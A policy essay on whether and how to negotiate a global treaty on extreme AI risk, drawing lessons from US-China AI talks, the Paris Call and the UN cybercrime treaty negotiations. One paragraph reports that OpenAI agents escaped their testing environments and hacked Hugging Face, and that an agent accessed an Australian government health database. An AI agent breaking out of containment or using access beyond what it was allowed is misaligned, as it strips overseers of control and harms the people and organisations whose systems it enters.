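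The weak point is that an extension needs the parties' consent, so a government that wanted to resume the race could reject every proposed condition and wait for the five years to run out. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a deadlock would instead keep the limits in place, even if the danger had passed, because the council can change them only by consensus.

The right to leave also has a poor record. The United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002, and North Korea announced in 2003 that it was leaving the NPT, a withdrawal that many parties do not recognise. Finke would omit the withdrawal clause if no outside country had a realistic chance of developing frontier AI.

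### What US-China talks produced in 2026

The United States and China held one round of government talks on AI in Geneva in 2024. Chow (2026) reports in *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* that they agreed to resume talks at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. Former American officials supported the talks partly because they would give Washington insight into China's advances and vulnerabilities.

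China and the United States held their first dialogue on AI in September as part of a round of trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that President Trump was publicly rejecting AI guardrails at the time.

When President Xi visited Washington later that month, the two governments agreed to set up a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes their announcements, which are almost identical except that the White House calls the talks the "Super Intelligence" dialogue. The Trump administration uses that term for AI in general, so the name does not mean that the two sides are discussing the superhuman systems that Scher and colleagues want to ban.

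US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Shared testing methods would be useful for either of the treaties described above, but governments can exchange them without promising to act on the test results.

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports Bessent as saying afterwards that they had agreed no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The Chinese account, in Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), is less specific. It reports Xi as saying that the two countries should coordinate on AI safety risks and keep AI under human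 control, but does not mention a military agreement or the session of the AI dialogue that the governments had planned for November. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the military pledge would work.

The talks have produced a forum, a promised alert channel and a loosely worded pledge. None of these limits what a company may train or release, but they resemble the confidence-building that Scher and colleagues would start with. The two presidents are due to meet again in Miami in mid-December.

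The dispute over chips suggests that a stronger agreement would be hard to reach. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese customers rent in data centres abroad. Bessent described the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Under the 2025 draft, the United States would have to give up that lead and control the world's chips jointly with China.

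### The objection that this would be a cartel

Countries left out of the negotiations could see a US-China agreement as a cartel, in which two rivals share control of a valuable technology and stop everyone else from catching up. The 2025 draft gives them some reason to think so. If Brazil joined, for example, it would have no vote on the rules. A Brazilian university that wanted to train a model on 16 chips for a couple of weeks would have to disclose all its code and data and get written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors.

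The NPT met similar resentment. India refused to join, calling the treaty discriminatory because it let five countries keep nuclear weapons and banned them for everyone else. India, Pakistan and North Korea all later tested nuclear weapons. Scher and colleagues consider even a few such exceptions unacceptable for AI, because they think a single superintelligence would be as dangerous as a large nuclear war. Their plan therefore needs the cooperation of the countries most likely to resent it.

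They defend the two-member council on practical grounds, arguing that no agreement can work without the United States and China and that a small council can change the rules quickly. They leave open which other countries might join it, and expect powerful states to bargain for seats. They also expect most governments to sign once they understand the danger, with benefits for those that join and sanctions for those that refuse. The draft is fairer than the NPT in one respect, because its founders would have to obey the same training limits as everyone else.

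This reply is convincing only if other governments come to share the fear of superintelligence. They may then accept an unequal agreement because they want the protection. Otherwise, the coalition will have to rely on withholding chips and imposing sanctions, as a cartel would.

Countries left out of the agreement might respond as Russia did to the Budapest Convention, by promoting a rival treaty that other countries could help write. A US-China agreement would be harder to challenge this way, since no country outside it would have comparable AI companies. But the two powers would need cooperation from Taiwan, which makes the chips, and the Netherlands, which makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, and both could ask for a say in the rules in return.

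## The view that a global AI treaty should not be attempted now

Russia's response to the Budapest Convention also makes some opponents of any global AI talks fear that such talks would give Russia or China another chance to promote their own rules. Other opponents think treaties are too slow and rigid for a technology that changes every few months. The US government rejects international control of AI on principle.

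### Russia's campaign for an information security treaty

Since 1998 Russia has also sought a UN treaty on "information security". Unlike the cybercrime treaty, it would deal mainly with what states do to each other through computer networks. Pavlova, Painter and Ashton-Hart trace the campaign and argue against it in *Has Russia Overplayed Its Hand in UN Cyber Negotiations?* (2026). They know the talks well but are not neutral. Painter was the US State Department's first cyber diplomat, and Ashton-Hart led a technology industry delegation to the cybercrime negotiations.

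Russia circulated versions of its proposal with China in 2011, with the Shanghai Cooperation Organisation (a regional security group that includes both countries) in 2015, and with Belarus, North Korea, Nicaragua and Syria in 2023. It wanted to restrict online content that might threaten a government's stability, and to give states more control over the internet, which companies and engineers now help run. The 2023 proposal would also have ruled out accusing a state of a cyberattack without proof, especially to justify sanctions. Proof often depends on secret intelligence, so guilty states could escape blame if the standard of proof were demanding. Pavlova and colleagues suspect that Russia also hoped to ban "cyber weapons" in which the West was ahead, and then ignore the ban.

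Most UN members opposed the treaty. Some of their objections apply to a treaty on extreme AI risk better than others:

| Objection to an information security treaty | How well it applies to AI |
|---|---|
| International law already covers states' conduct online, and a new treaty could cast doubt on older ones such as the Geneva Conventions | Weakly, because no global treaty limits what AI developers may build |
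| The technology has both civilian and military uses, so states cannot classify and restrict it as a weapon | Well for AI models, less well for the large data centres that train them |
| Technology changes faster than diplomats can write treaties | Very well |
| The treaty would threaten human rights and free expression | Depends on the text: a limit on training need not affect speech, but rules on what chatbots may say would |
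| State control of internet governance would harm rights and innovation | Partly, because a strict AI treaty would give governments new powers over researchers as well as large companies |
| Russia, China and others would not comply | Well, unless other parties can verify compliance |
| States need time to develop norms before they accept binding duties | Well, because safety testing of frontier AI is only a few years old |

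Russia hoped that a UN group of government experts, which first met in 2004, would lead to treaty negotiations. The group worked by consensus and ended in deadlock. In a second group, which began in 2009, the United States tried to prevent a treaty by joining Russia in proposing voluntary norms and confidence-building measures. Later groups expanded these norms and measures in 2013 and 2015, and agreed in principle that international law applies in cyberspace.

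The 2015 group, which included Russian, Chinese and American experts, listed 11 norms. States should not damage another country's critical infrastructure, attack its computer emergency teams, or knowingly let anyone use their territory for unlawful cyber operations. They should also help countries under attack, report software flaws responsibly, keep supply chains secure and respect human rights online.

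Russia's campaign for a treaty continues. In 2025 the General Assembly created a permanent forum on cybersecurity, the Global Mechanism, to replace the temporary groups, according to the Stimson Center's *The UN Security Council in the AI Era*. Pavlova and colleagues expect Russia to use the forum to press for binding commitments. As of May 2026 Russia had not asked the General Assembly to open treaty negotiations, and its draft had attracted little support.

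That could change, because a simple majority can start negotiations. When Russia and France proposed competing resolutions on the new forum, most states voted for both, even though the texts partly contradicted each other, so a government that has doubts about a Russian treaty may still vote to discuss one.

### The risk of giving rivals a forum

A majority can open treaty talks over the objections of the states that the talks will affect most. Those states then have to attend, or their rivals will write the text without them, but attending makes the process look legitimate. Pavlova and colleagues argue that this happened to the United States and its allies with the cybercrime treaty. They blocked many of Russia's proposals but ended up accepting a global alternative to the Budapest Convention, which they had wanted to keep as the main treaty.

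Negotiations also take up the time of scarce experts. Small countries had to send officials who would otherwise have been working on cybercrime cases. Pavlova and colleagues think the states agreed more from fatigue than because their views had converged. Since a treaty creates a permanent conference and allows protocols, a government that loses an argument can raise it again a few years later.

AI talks may be especially easy to redirect because "safety" can mean so many things. A government could start by discussing engineered pandemics and later demand that chatbots avoid "extremist" opinions or that foreign companies hand over their code. Pavlova and colleagues expect Russia and others to add AI to the cybercrime protocol, partly to gauge support for an AI "safety" treaty. China's proposal that the protocol outlaw AI-assisted false information would regulate speech and do nothing to prevent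 a catastrophe.

The cybercrime talks are also evidence against this argument. Russia chose the subject but did not get the treaty it wanted, and Pavlova and colleagues conclude that setting the agenda does not guarantee control over the outcome. Many more countries joined the Budapest Convention after the UN talks began, because joining no longer looked like an attempt to block the talks. So far, the forum has harmed Western governments more by taking up their time and reducing their influence than by imposing rules they did not want.

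Refusing to negotiate has its own risks. Pavlova and colleagues warn that leaving Russia with the only proposal on the table is "a recipe for failure", and they want democracies to develop an alternative with poorer countries. Their case against a Russian treaty on information security does not rule out a well-prepared treaty on another subject.

Russia is not currently asking for a strong AI treaty either. Its deputy ambassador told the Security Council in September 2026 that states should decide on AI controls nationally (Shang and Tan, 2026, *安理会讨论人工智能发展与安全风险应对*). He also said that any dialogue should be between governments and by consensus. Consensus would give Russia a veto, and a strictly intergovernmental forum could exclude the companies and researchers who know most about the technology. If talks did open, Russia would probably begin by contesting the procedure, as it has in the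 Global Mechanism.

### The case for voluntary norms

A treaty has to define what it restricts, and definitions of dangerous AI, like limits on computing power, go out of date quickly. Technical experts can revise a voluntary standard at their next meeting, whereas a treaty amendment usually needs approval from national parliaments.

Dual use makes the definitions even harder. A model that helps a scientist design a vaccine may help someone else design a pathogen, so a ban on the model would also stop the useful work. A norm can address what people do with the technology and allow judgement in each case. Companies may also be more candid about a dangerous test result if admitting it does not expose them to a penalty.

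Supporters of this approach can still accept binding law later. The cybercrime treaty's drafters could draw on decades of criminal cases and national laws, while governments have little experience of regulating frontier AI. Voluntary rules would let governments learn which tests and safeguards work before making any compulsory.

However, the record of the cyber norms is discouraging. In December 2015, only months after the experts agreed that states should not damage critical infrastructure, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over this and other attacks. China has also resisted stronger norms. According to Pavlova and colleagues, a UN working group deleted from its final report, at China's insistence, a paragraph suggesting that states were responsible for proxies operating from their territory.

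They answer that a treaty would not have stopped Russia either, because Russia also breaks binding law. They argue that what matters is whether a state faces consequences for breaking a rule. This is a good reason to doubt that legal status alone changes behaviour. But it does not help the case for voluntary norms much, because governments find it even harder to punish a state for breaking a non-binding promise. The stakes are also different, since Ukraine restored its electricity within hours, whereas an engineered pandemic could kill millions of people before anyone worked out who was responsible.

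### Why the US government rejects global governance of AI

Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, "We totally reject global governance of AI" (Kratsios 2026, *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*). He argued that countries have different needs, so they should govern AI locally. He warned that international bureaucracies could use safety as a pretext for tyranny. He also said that a focus on "speculative risks" protects established companies from competition and keeps developing countries out of the AI economy. His example of excessive fear was nuclear power, which he thinks the world left largely unused for decades.

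President Trump repeated this position at the General Assembly on 22 September, rejecting any "globalist scheme" to control AI. He said he would not stifle something "bigger than the industrial revolution", according to Xinhua's *Trump rejects calls for int'l regulation on AI* (2026). The next day, Kratsios told the Security Council that international dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports.

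A serious argument against a global AI treaty is that it could concentrate power. An international body that could stop anyone from building dangerous AI could also decide who may build AI at all. If it made a bad rule, or a group of governments gained control of it, no country would be free to try a different approach and show that it worked better. This argument is strongest against plans like the 2025 draft by Scher and colleagues, which would monitor anyone with more than 16 advanced chips. It is weaker against a treaty that requires each country to test models under its own laws.

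American officials do cooperate on AI when nobody has authority over them. At the New Delhi summit, the United States joined 91 countries and international organisations, including China, in signing a declaration, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. In June, the State Department's Jacob Helberg called the administration "highly skeptical of supranational bodies", but he saw possible benefits in coordinating on cyberattacks, threats to infrastructure and deepfakes, according to Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on ‘real-world harms’* (2026). The channel for AI incidents that Washington agreed with Beijing in September is another example of such cooperation.

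The administration is also trying to spread American rules as an alternative to global ones. CSIS's *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals* describes a policy of setting standards in practice by exporting American chips, models and software. Other countries would then depend on rules made by Washington and American companies, and would have less say in them than in a UN treaty. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that AI governance should be local.

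Local rules also cannot deal with harm that crosses borders. In July 2026, AI agents built by OpenAI broke out of their testing environments and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to the Center on International Cooperation's summary of an account by the UN's scientific panel. In September, Australia's prime minister disclosed that an OpenAI agent had accessed a government database of health statistics. Australian regulators do not supervise how OpenAI tests its models in the United States.

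While this policy lasts, the United States, which has the leading AI companies, would probably not join a global treaty. A treaty is therefore unlikely soon, but this is a weaker reason to delay negotiations, because talks that began in 2027 and took as long as those on the two UN treaties would outlast Trump's presidency, which ends in January 2029. The risk is that his successor would inherit a text that other governments had written with little American help.

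### Informal diplomacy and the Paris Call

Governments that cannot agree on a treaty can still talk through informal diplomacy. In *Mitigating Catastrophic AI-Risks*, a research project at the Geneva Graduate Institute, Ebner, Jamal and colleagues use this term for flexible channels that aim to build trust and include companies, academics and campaign groups. They surveyed and interviewed experts and found that cooperation was most feasible on incident reporting, training for countries with less expertise, and a shared classification of risks. None of these requires a country to reveal sensitive technical details or share its computing power.

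The experts trusted companies least of the groups involved, mainly because of their profit motive and secrecy, even though companies have much of the knowledge that any agreement would need. Ebner and colleagues recommend informal diplomacy as a bridge to binding rules but say it is no substitute for them, so opponents of a treaty have to expect more from informal diplomacy than its advocates do.

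Another substitute is the political declaration, which governments can sign without asking their parliaments. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in September 2026 the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body. The call does not oblige anyone to introduce either.

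The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November, at a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron. Its first signatories were France, Canada, Finland, Norway, the Netherlands and Bahrain, along with ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral. According to the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026), four research and civil society groups also supported it, and it remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's copy, published a day later as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026), adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone but omits one company, Sakana AI.

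The signatories promise to develop a common framework for evaluating frontier models and to publish their non-sensitive findings in a standard format. Developers commit to disclosing known risks and to being able to shut down models under their control, even during training. Governments promise confidential channels for whistleblowers. The declaration names loss of control as well as cyberattacks and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, so it addresses extreme AI risk.

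Many of the promises are loosely worded. Developers will support independent testing only "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and the signatories will explore whether a mechanism for cooperating on incidents would help. The declaration has no deadlines, penalties or inspectors. Its French and Dutch versions list verification among the urgent priorities, while the Canadian version leaves the word out.

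Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, notes that the Paris Call also sets no shared limit on how much risk a developer may take. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, said the declaration lacked teeth. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, did not sign it, even though it was voluntary and had many qualifications. Google and Meta did not sign either. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent did take part in the meeting.

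### Why voluntary rules may not restrain competitors

The main reply to all these substitutes is that a company or country will not keep a costly promise if it expects its rivals to break theirs. Suppose two companies have each promised to spend six months testing a new model. Either could release early and take customers from the other. The numbers below are invented, and show how much the first company gains in each case:

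| | Rival tests | Rival releases early |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests | 3 | 0 |
| Company releases early | 4 | 1 |

The company gains one more point by releasing early, whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release early and get 1 point each. They would have got 3 points each if both had kept their promises.

Supporters of voluntary rules can object that a disaster would hurt the company that caused it. Suppose this danger reduces the gain from releasing early alone from 4 to 2. The company now does better to test if its rival tests, but still does better to release early if its rival releases early. With these numbers, it will test only if it thinks its rival is more likely than not to test. Declarations and informal talks could help by giving each side reason to trust the other. But they would have to overcome a great deal of suspicion between the United States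 and China, and a company that expected its rival to release early would still do the same.

Companies can sometimes hold each other to their promises, because one that breaks a promise may later lose its partners' cooperation. This works less well if a few months' lead in AI could bring a lasting advantage, since the threat of retaliation would then matter little. Ebner and colleagues cite researchers' warnings that such races may lead competitors to deploy unsafe systems.

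Some of the competitors seem to agree that they need outside rules. *AI researchers urge international safeguards* (Hsiao, 2026) reports that more than 1,100 employees and executives of AI companies called in July 2026 for an international framework that could deliberately slow frontier development. In September the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic asked the UN Security Council for common standards. Anthropic's Dario Amodei also proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, and ways for states to verify what frontier models can do (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). British Foreign Secretary Ed Miliband told the same meeting that the companies were right to say they could not prevent disaster alone (Borenstein and Peltz, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*,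 2026). Kratsios suspects that safety rules protect established companies, and these companies could afford compliance costs that might ruin a smaller rival.

A binding treaty solves the problem only if the expected penalty for cheating exceeds the gain. In the original example, the company gains one point by breaking its promise, so the expected penalty must be more than one point. If inspectors caught one violation in five, the penalty itself would have to be more than five points. If they caught none, even a severe penalty would make no difference, and the treaty would restrain the company no better than the Paris Call.

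## How the cybercrime treaty found its majority

In 2019 the United States, Japan and every member of the European Union voted against negotiating a UN cybercrime treaty, but they lost and the talks went ahead. Five years later they let the finished treaty pass without a vote, while Russia, which had asked for the treaty, complained that most of its proposals were missing. Countries outside both camps had decided most of the disputes.

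### Russia's first draft

Russia helped negotiate the Budapest Convention but was the only member of the Council of Europe that never signed it, according to Meduza. It objected to one provision, which it said weakened a state's control over evidence on its own territory. A former Council of Europe official who worked on the convention says Russia misread the provision. Russia also told nonaligned countries that the convention served Western interests. Many found this persuasive, Pavlova and colleagues write.

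In October 2017 Russia sent the UN its own text, the *Draft United Nations Convention on Cooperation in Combating Information Crimes*. It covered hacking, malicious software and child pornography, but also spam, copyright infringement and publishing another country's state secrets online. One article protected state sovereignty, and another required human rights safeguards on police powers and cited the main UN treaty on civil and political rights.

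This draft did not list extremism or incitement to subversion, the offences that later alarmed critics most. Russia added them in a second draft in July 2021, after the UN had agreed to negotiate, so governments that voted for talks in 2019 had not endorsed those offences.

### The 2019 vote and what each group wanted

The General Assembly voted 79 to 60 on 27 December 2019 to open the talks, with 33 states abstaining and 21 not voting, according to the roll call for the UN General Assembly's *Countering the use of information and communications technologies for criminal purposes* (2019). The resolution needed only more votes in favour than against, so it passed with the support of 41% of member states.

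Thirty-one African countries voted for the resolution and only one, Cabo Verde, voted against. Without those 31 votes, it would have lost by 48 to 60. India, Indonesia, Singapore and Jamaica also supported it, while Brazil and Mexico abstained.

*So Close, So Far* (Bannelier and Lostri, 2024) describes three groups in the negotiations. One group, made up of Russia, China and a small number of allies, wanted a long list of crimes, including some speech offences. It resisted human rights clauses, which Russia said did not belong in a crime treaty. Another group, the states close to the Budapest Convention, wanted a short list of clearly defined crimes and strong limits on police powers.

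Caribbean countries, South Africa and others in the middle wanted cooperation, training and technical help. Their police might trace a fraud to an email account but have no practical way to get its records from a foreign company. In 2021, Haiti's delegate, speaking for the Caribbean Community, said developing countries often lacked the laws, networks and security to deal with cybercrime.

These countries had no strong reason to follow either camp on every article. They did not need Russia's list of crimes, since a ban on "extremist" posts would not help them investigate fraud. Nor did they want everything the Western states proposed, because strict limits on sharing evidence would have defeated their main purpose.

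### The 2021 decision on voting rules

In May 2021 Russia asked the General Assembly to approve rules under which a simple majority could adopt the treaty text. Russia had worked out a compromise on procedure with the United States, which withdrew its support when Russia rushed the proposal to a vote while other governments still expected consultations.

Brazil proposed a two-thirds majority instead. Its delegate argued that a simple majority would let the committee overrule up to 49% of states, and that a treaty adopted this way might lack the support it needed to be useful. The UN General Assembly's *71st plenary meeting* (2021) records that he cited the high seas negotiations as a precedent. The European Union had worried about decisions without full consensus, but backed Brazil because the two-thirds rule would still stop one or two states from blocking the treaty. China and Cuba opposed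 the change.

Brazil's amendment passed by 88 votes to 42, with 32 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts Resolution Outlining Terms for Negotiating Cybercrime Treaty*.

In the 2019 vote, Russia's side won 57% of the votes cast for or against. That was enough to start the talks but well short of the two-thirds now required to adopt a text. The 60 states that voted against made up 43%, more than the third needed to block one. The Western states therefore entered the negotiations with a collective veto, although none had one alone. Taking part was an acceptable risk for them because they could probably stop a treaty they found intolerable.

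The Caribbean countries also got something they wanted. Many small states have no diplomats in Vienna, so the Assembly agreed without a vote to hold three of the six sessions in New York. It also appealed more strongly for money to help poorer delegations attend.

### How the opponents narrowed the text

Governments that had voted against the talks took a large part in running them. The chair, Faouzia Boumaiza Mebarki, was Algerian, but seven of the 13 vice-chairs came from countries that had voted no, including the United States, Japan and Australia. In the final session, the Australian vice-chair coordinated informal talks on police powers and international cooperation.

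Russia had hoped that its 2021 draft would be the basis of the treaty. EU Cyber Direct's *Russia's Vision for a Cybercrime Treaty* examined the 69-page draft and found many of its crimes vague enough to use against dissent or parody. The adopted text is very different:

| Subject | Russia's 2021 draft | Adopted treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Crimes | Attacks on computers, plus extremism, terrorism, incitement to subversion, drug sales, counterfeit medicines and encouragement of suicide | Ten main offences: attacks on computers and data, forgery, theft or fraud, and sexual offences |
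| False information | A crime to create or use digital data "to mislead the user" | No such offence |
| Politically motivated requests | A state could not refuse to help on the ground that the offence was political | A state may refuse if it has substantial grounds to believe the purpose is to punish someone for their political opinions, religion, race or similar |
| Human rights | Weaker safeguards than the Budapest Convention | A general clause against suppressing rights, plus safeguards on police powers |
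| Electronic evidence | Investigative powers for any crime committed with digital technology | International sharing for the listed offences and other serious crimes |

Most of the cuts to the treaty's list of crimes came well before negotiations ended. A working text from November 2022 listed nearly 30 crimes, but the chair's first full draft, in May 2023, had about a dozen. Some governments later tried and failed to restore the others.

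Russia's own account also indicates that it lost much of this argument. The Russian Foreign Ministry's *The First Global Treaty against Cybercrime* says that little of the 2021 draft remains and that the treaty reproduces or improves the main rules of the Budapest Convention. Russia has a motive to stress its losses, since it wants a protocol covering more crimes, but the article also lists gains, such as an explanatory note allowing an "investigation" to begin while a crime is still in progress.

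The Western states had much less success limiting the exchange of evidence. Canada and New Zealand tried to restrict cooperation to the crimes listed in the treaty but did not get enough support. *The final call* (Walker and Oliveira, 2024) reports that most governments had favoured broad cooperation from early on, and that the wish to collect and share electronic evidence drove the negotiations. The study was written for a research group on organised crime and received British government funding.

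The final treaty was close to what the countries in the middle had wanted, with a short list of crimes and wide access to evidence. They got less of what they wanted on practical help, because the chapter on technical assistance concentrates on tracking and collecting data and contains little about training judges or using the evidence properly in court.

### The failed session of February 2024

The committee had planned to finish in New York on 9 February 2024, but by then it had not settled the treaty's title, its list of crimes, the scope of evidence-sharing or the safeguards.

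Russia argued that the UN had asked for a "comprehensive" convention, and submitted English dictionary definitions to show that this meant covering many crimes. It then offered to replace several disputed articles with one that would have required states to outlaw extremism, incitement to subversion, drug trafficking, the "rehabilitation of Nazism" and other acts when committed online. Opponents said this catch-all article would make the treaty ambiguous and undermine trust.

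The chair suggested leaving additional crimes to a later protocol. Western governments disliked the idea, and Russia wanted guarantees that the protocol talks would happen.

Canada, on behalf of 66 states and the European Union, proposed a clause saying that nothing in the treaty permitted the repression of expression, belief or peaceful assembly. The clause was meant to avoid Russia's objection to human rights provisions by placing certain conduct outside the treaty, without telling states what their criminal law should contain. Bannelier and Lostri thought it might bring the two sides together but that agreement would be difficult. A version of the clause later became Article 6(2).

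The Western states had also disagreed among themselves. The European Union wanted strong protection for personal data, while the United States denied that data protection was a universally recognised right. They accepted a compromise that lets each state transfer data according to its own law and international obligations.

Instead of voting, the committee suspended the session. The General Assembly gave it up to ten more days.

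### The votes Iran forced in August 2024

When the committee met again on 29 July, the chair tried to settle the remaining disputes together by trading concessions between the two sides. Her package kept the human rights clauses that Western states insisted on and included a promise to Russia of talks on a protocol. It also covered the title, the scope of cooperation and the articles on child sexual abuse material. She circulated the main proposals on 5 August, and delegates had the final text in all six UN languages two days later.

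On 8 August Iran objected to several provisions. The chair announced that efforts at consensus had been exhausted, as the rules required before any vote, and Iran asked the committee to vote on deleting them one by one. The UN General Assembly's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee to Elaborate a Comprehensive International Convention* (2024) lists how each country voted:

| What Iran wanted to delete | For deletion | Against | Abstained |
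|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Article 6(2): the treaty does not permit the suppression of human rights | 23 | 102 | 26 |
| Article 14(1): the words "and without right" in the offence on child sexual abuse material | 44 | 98 | 11 |
| Article 14(3): an option to limit that offence to certain kinds of material | 51 | 94 | 10 |
| Article 16(1): the words "and without right" in the offence on intimate images | 38 | 99 | 13 |
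| Article 16(3): an optional rule on intimate images of people under 18 | 34 | 99 | 19 |
| Article 24: safeguards on police powers | 11 | 110 | 30 |
| Article 40(22): the right to refuse requests that discriminate or persecute | 25 | 109 | 17 |

The words "and without right" protect people who have a lawful reason to handle the material, such as police officers. Some governments thought these words and the optional rules allowed immoral conduct, so Iran had more support on Articles 14 and 16 than on human rights.

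Iran needed two-thirds of the votes each time and never got even half. Nine states, including Iran and Russia, voted for deletion all seven times. China was more cautious. It supported Iran on the right to refuse requests but abstained on Article 6(2), and the report records no Chinese vote on Article 24.

Russia's wider group was also less united than its statements suggested. Egypt had spoken in the session for 31 UN members, including Russia and China, but only 15 of them voted to delete Article 6(2). Eleven abstained, three voted to keep it and two did not vote.

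Many of the countries that helped Russia open the talks did not support Russia at the end. Of the 79 that voted in 2019 to open them, 21 voted to delete Article 6(2), 19 voted to keep it, 19 abstained and 20 did not vote. South Africa, Thailand, Rwanda and Jamaica were among those that voted to keep it. India voted for deletion, but sided against Iran on Article 24 and all the provisions on sexual offences.

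The Western states could not have won these votes alone. Of the 102 votes to keep Article 6(2), 54 came from countries that had opposed the talks in 2019 and 48 from countries that had supported them, abstained or not voted. ORF Middle East, part of an Indian think tank, names Indonesia, Mexico, Singapore and South Africa as swing voters. All four voted to keep the right to refuse persecutory requests, although Indonesia and Singapore abstained on Article 6(2).

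Fewer governments probably supported the human rights clauses than voted to keep them. A government that disliked a clause might still have voted to keep it, because deleting one part of the package could have reopened the rest. The voting rule also favored the chair's text, which stood unless two-thirds of voters wanted to change it. If supporters of Article 14(3) had needed two-thirds to add it, they would have fallen three votes short.

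After the seven votes, the committee approved the whole treaty without one. Iran did not ask for an eighth.

### Convergence or negotiating fatigue

Pavlova and colleagues think the delegates agreed to the treaty mainly because they were tired. By February 2024 they had held seven two-week sessions, sometimes negotiating for more than 14 hours a day, and five rounds of consultations between sessions. The committee had also reached the limit of its budget. The head of UNODC instead called the treaty's adoption a major victory for multilateralism, according to the United Nations' *UN General Assembly adopts landmark convention on cybercrime* (2024).

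The last days of the talks support this explanation. Delegates had little time to study the final package, and the Russian Foreign Ministry complains of artificial time pressure. As soon as the committee approved the text, Pakistan, Iraq, Viet Nam and others expressed concerns about its provisions on children or human rights. McAdam concludes in *Should We Celebrate the UN Convention against Cybercrime?* that states compromised without reaching a real consensus.

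Exhaustion alone does not explain why delegates agreed in August. They were already exhausted in February, when they refused to agree, and tired negotiators can also give up without a treaty. By August they had a package that offered each side something, and the Assembly had authorised no further session.

Each side also had reasons to avoid failure. A collapse would have embarrassed Russia, the original sponsor, and could have damaged its campaign for a treaty on information security. According to the legal scholar Khasanova in *Cybercrime Negotiations*, the United States wanted to influence how other governments carried out the treaty and to oppose misuse of any protocol.

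Both explanations are partly right. Governments had come to agree on a core list of computer crimes and on the need to share evidence, and most were willing to accept the safeguards. But they had not agreed on crimes of speech, and in the final session the Russian Federation (2024) was still complaining that the draft left out its terrorism and extremism offences. Fatigue and the deadline help explain why delegates stopped arguing about these offences and postponed the issue.

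### What the US retreat costs

By the end of 2024, the United States had moved from rejecting the treaty to reluctantly accepting it, and its officials were promising to hold governments accountable for misusing it. Under President Trump, it has largely left the process. It did not sign in Hanoi in October 2025, and its delegation only watched the committee's next session. It has also cut funding for several programmes that train other countries to deal with cybercrime. Pavlova and colleagues expect the United States to contribute neither money nor experts to the treaty.

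The absence of the United States matters because it and a few Western-aligned countries have jurisdiction over most of the electronic evidence that police elsewhere need. If Jamaican police wanted messages held by an American company, for example, the treaty would not oblige the United States to help, even if Jamaica had ratified it.

Some countries can still request evidence from the United States through the Budapest Convention, which had 83 parties in May 2026, or through bilateral agreements. The loss is therefore greatest for countries covered by neither, many of which supported a UN treaty precisely to get this evidence. They may also get less training than they expected, because other donors have not replaced the American money. Pavlova and colleagues suggest that Russia and China could replace it, and might expect diplomatic support in return.

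The outlook has improved since May 2026 because Germany, Canada, India and Indonesia have signed. If they ratify, more evidence will become available under the treaty, but still not data that only American courts can order a company to hand over.

### Whether a middle bloc could do the same for AI

The General Assembly could open negotiations on an AI treaty over American objections, as it did for the cybercrime treaty in 2019. If it also adopted a two-thirds voting rule, countries outside the American and Chinese camps could decide many of the disputed clauses. They might use their votes to bargain for computing power, access to models and technical training, much as countries bargained for evidence in the cybercrime talks.

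Binding rules on extreme AI risks would first need a sponsor. Russia sponsored the cybercrime treaty, but it says that states should control AI nationally. The 21 leaders who in September 2026 joined the European Commission in calling for mandatory testing could sponsor the rules, although they would need many more votes.

An AI treaty would also be harder to draft. Western states were able to steer the cybercrime talks towards the Budapest Convention, but AI negotiators would have no such model. Few governments have staff who can judge whether a proposed safety test would work.

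The larger difficulty is that a limit on training frontier AI would achieve little without the United States and China, whereas a cybercrime treaty can be useful without the United States because any two parties can help each other investigate crimes.

A middle bloc would have more influence over AI products that companies want to sell abroad. If the European Union, India and Brazil all refused to admit models that had not passed a common safety test, American and Chinese developers would have a commercial reason to take it, whether or not their governments joined the treaty. But the test would not cover a model that a company kept for its own research, even if it was the company's most dangerous model.

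## How the high seas treaty joined rival groups of states

The high seas negotiators put several subjects into one treaty so that governments with different aims would each gain something from it. The cybercrime negotiators instead shortened a long list of crimes until most governments could accept it.

European governments and some other rich countries mainly wanted to protect marine life. Developing countries mainly wanted a fair share of the benefits from its genes, and help with training and technology. Bodansky (2024) argues in *Four Treaties in One* that agreement was possible only because a single package covered all these subjects, a strategy he calls "combine and conquer".

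### The four-part package

In 2011, a UN working group agreed by consensus on the package, which had the same four parts as the treaty today. The group recommended that states address the parts as a whole, so no government could take only the part it liked.

| Part | Who wanted it most | What they obtained | What they conceded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marine genetic resources | Developing countries | Guaranteed payments from rich parties, and access to samples and data | No permits for collecting, and no royalties for now |
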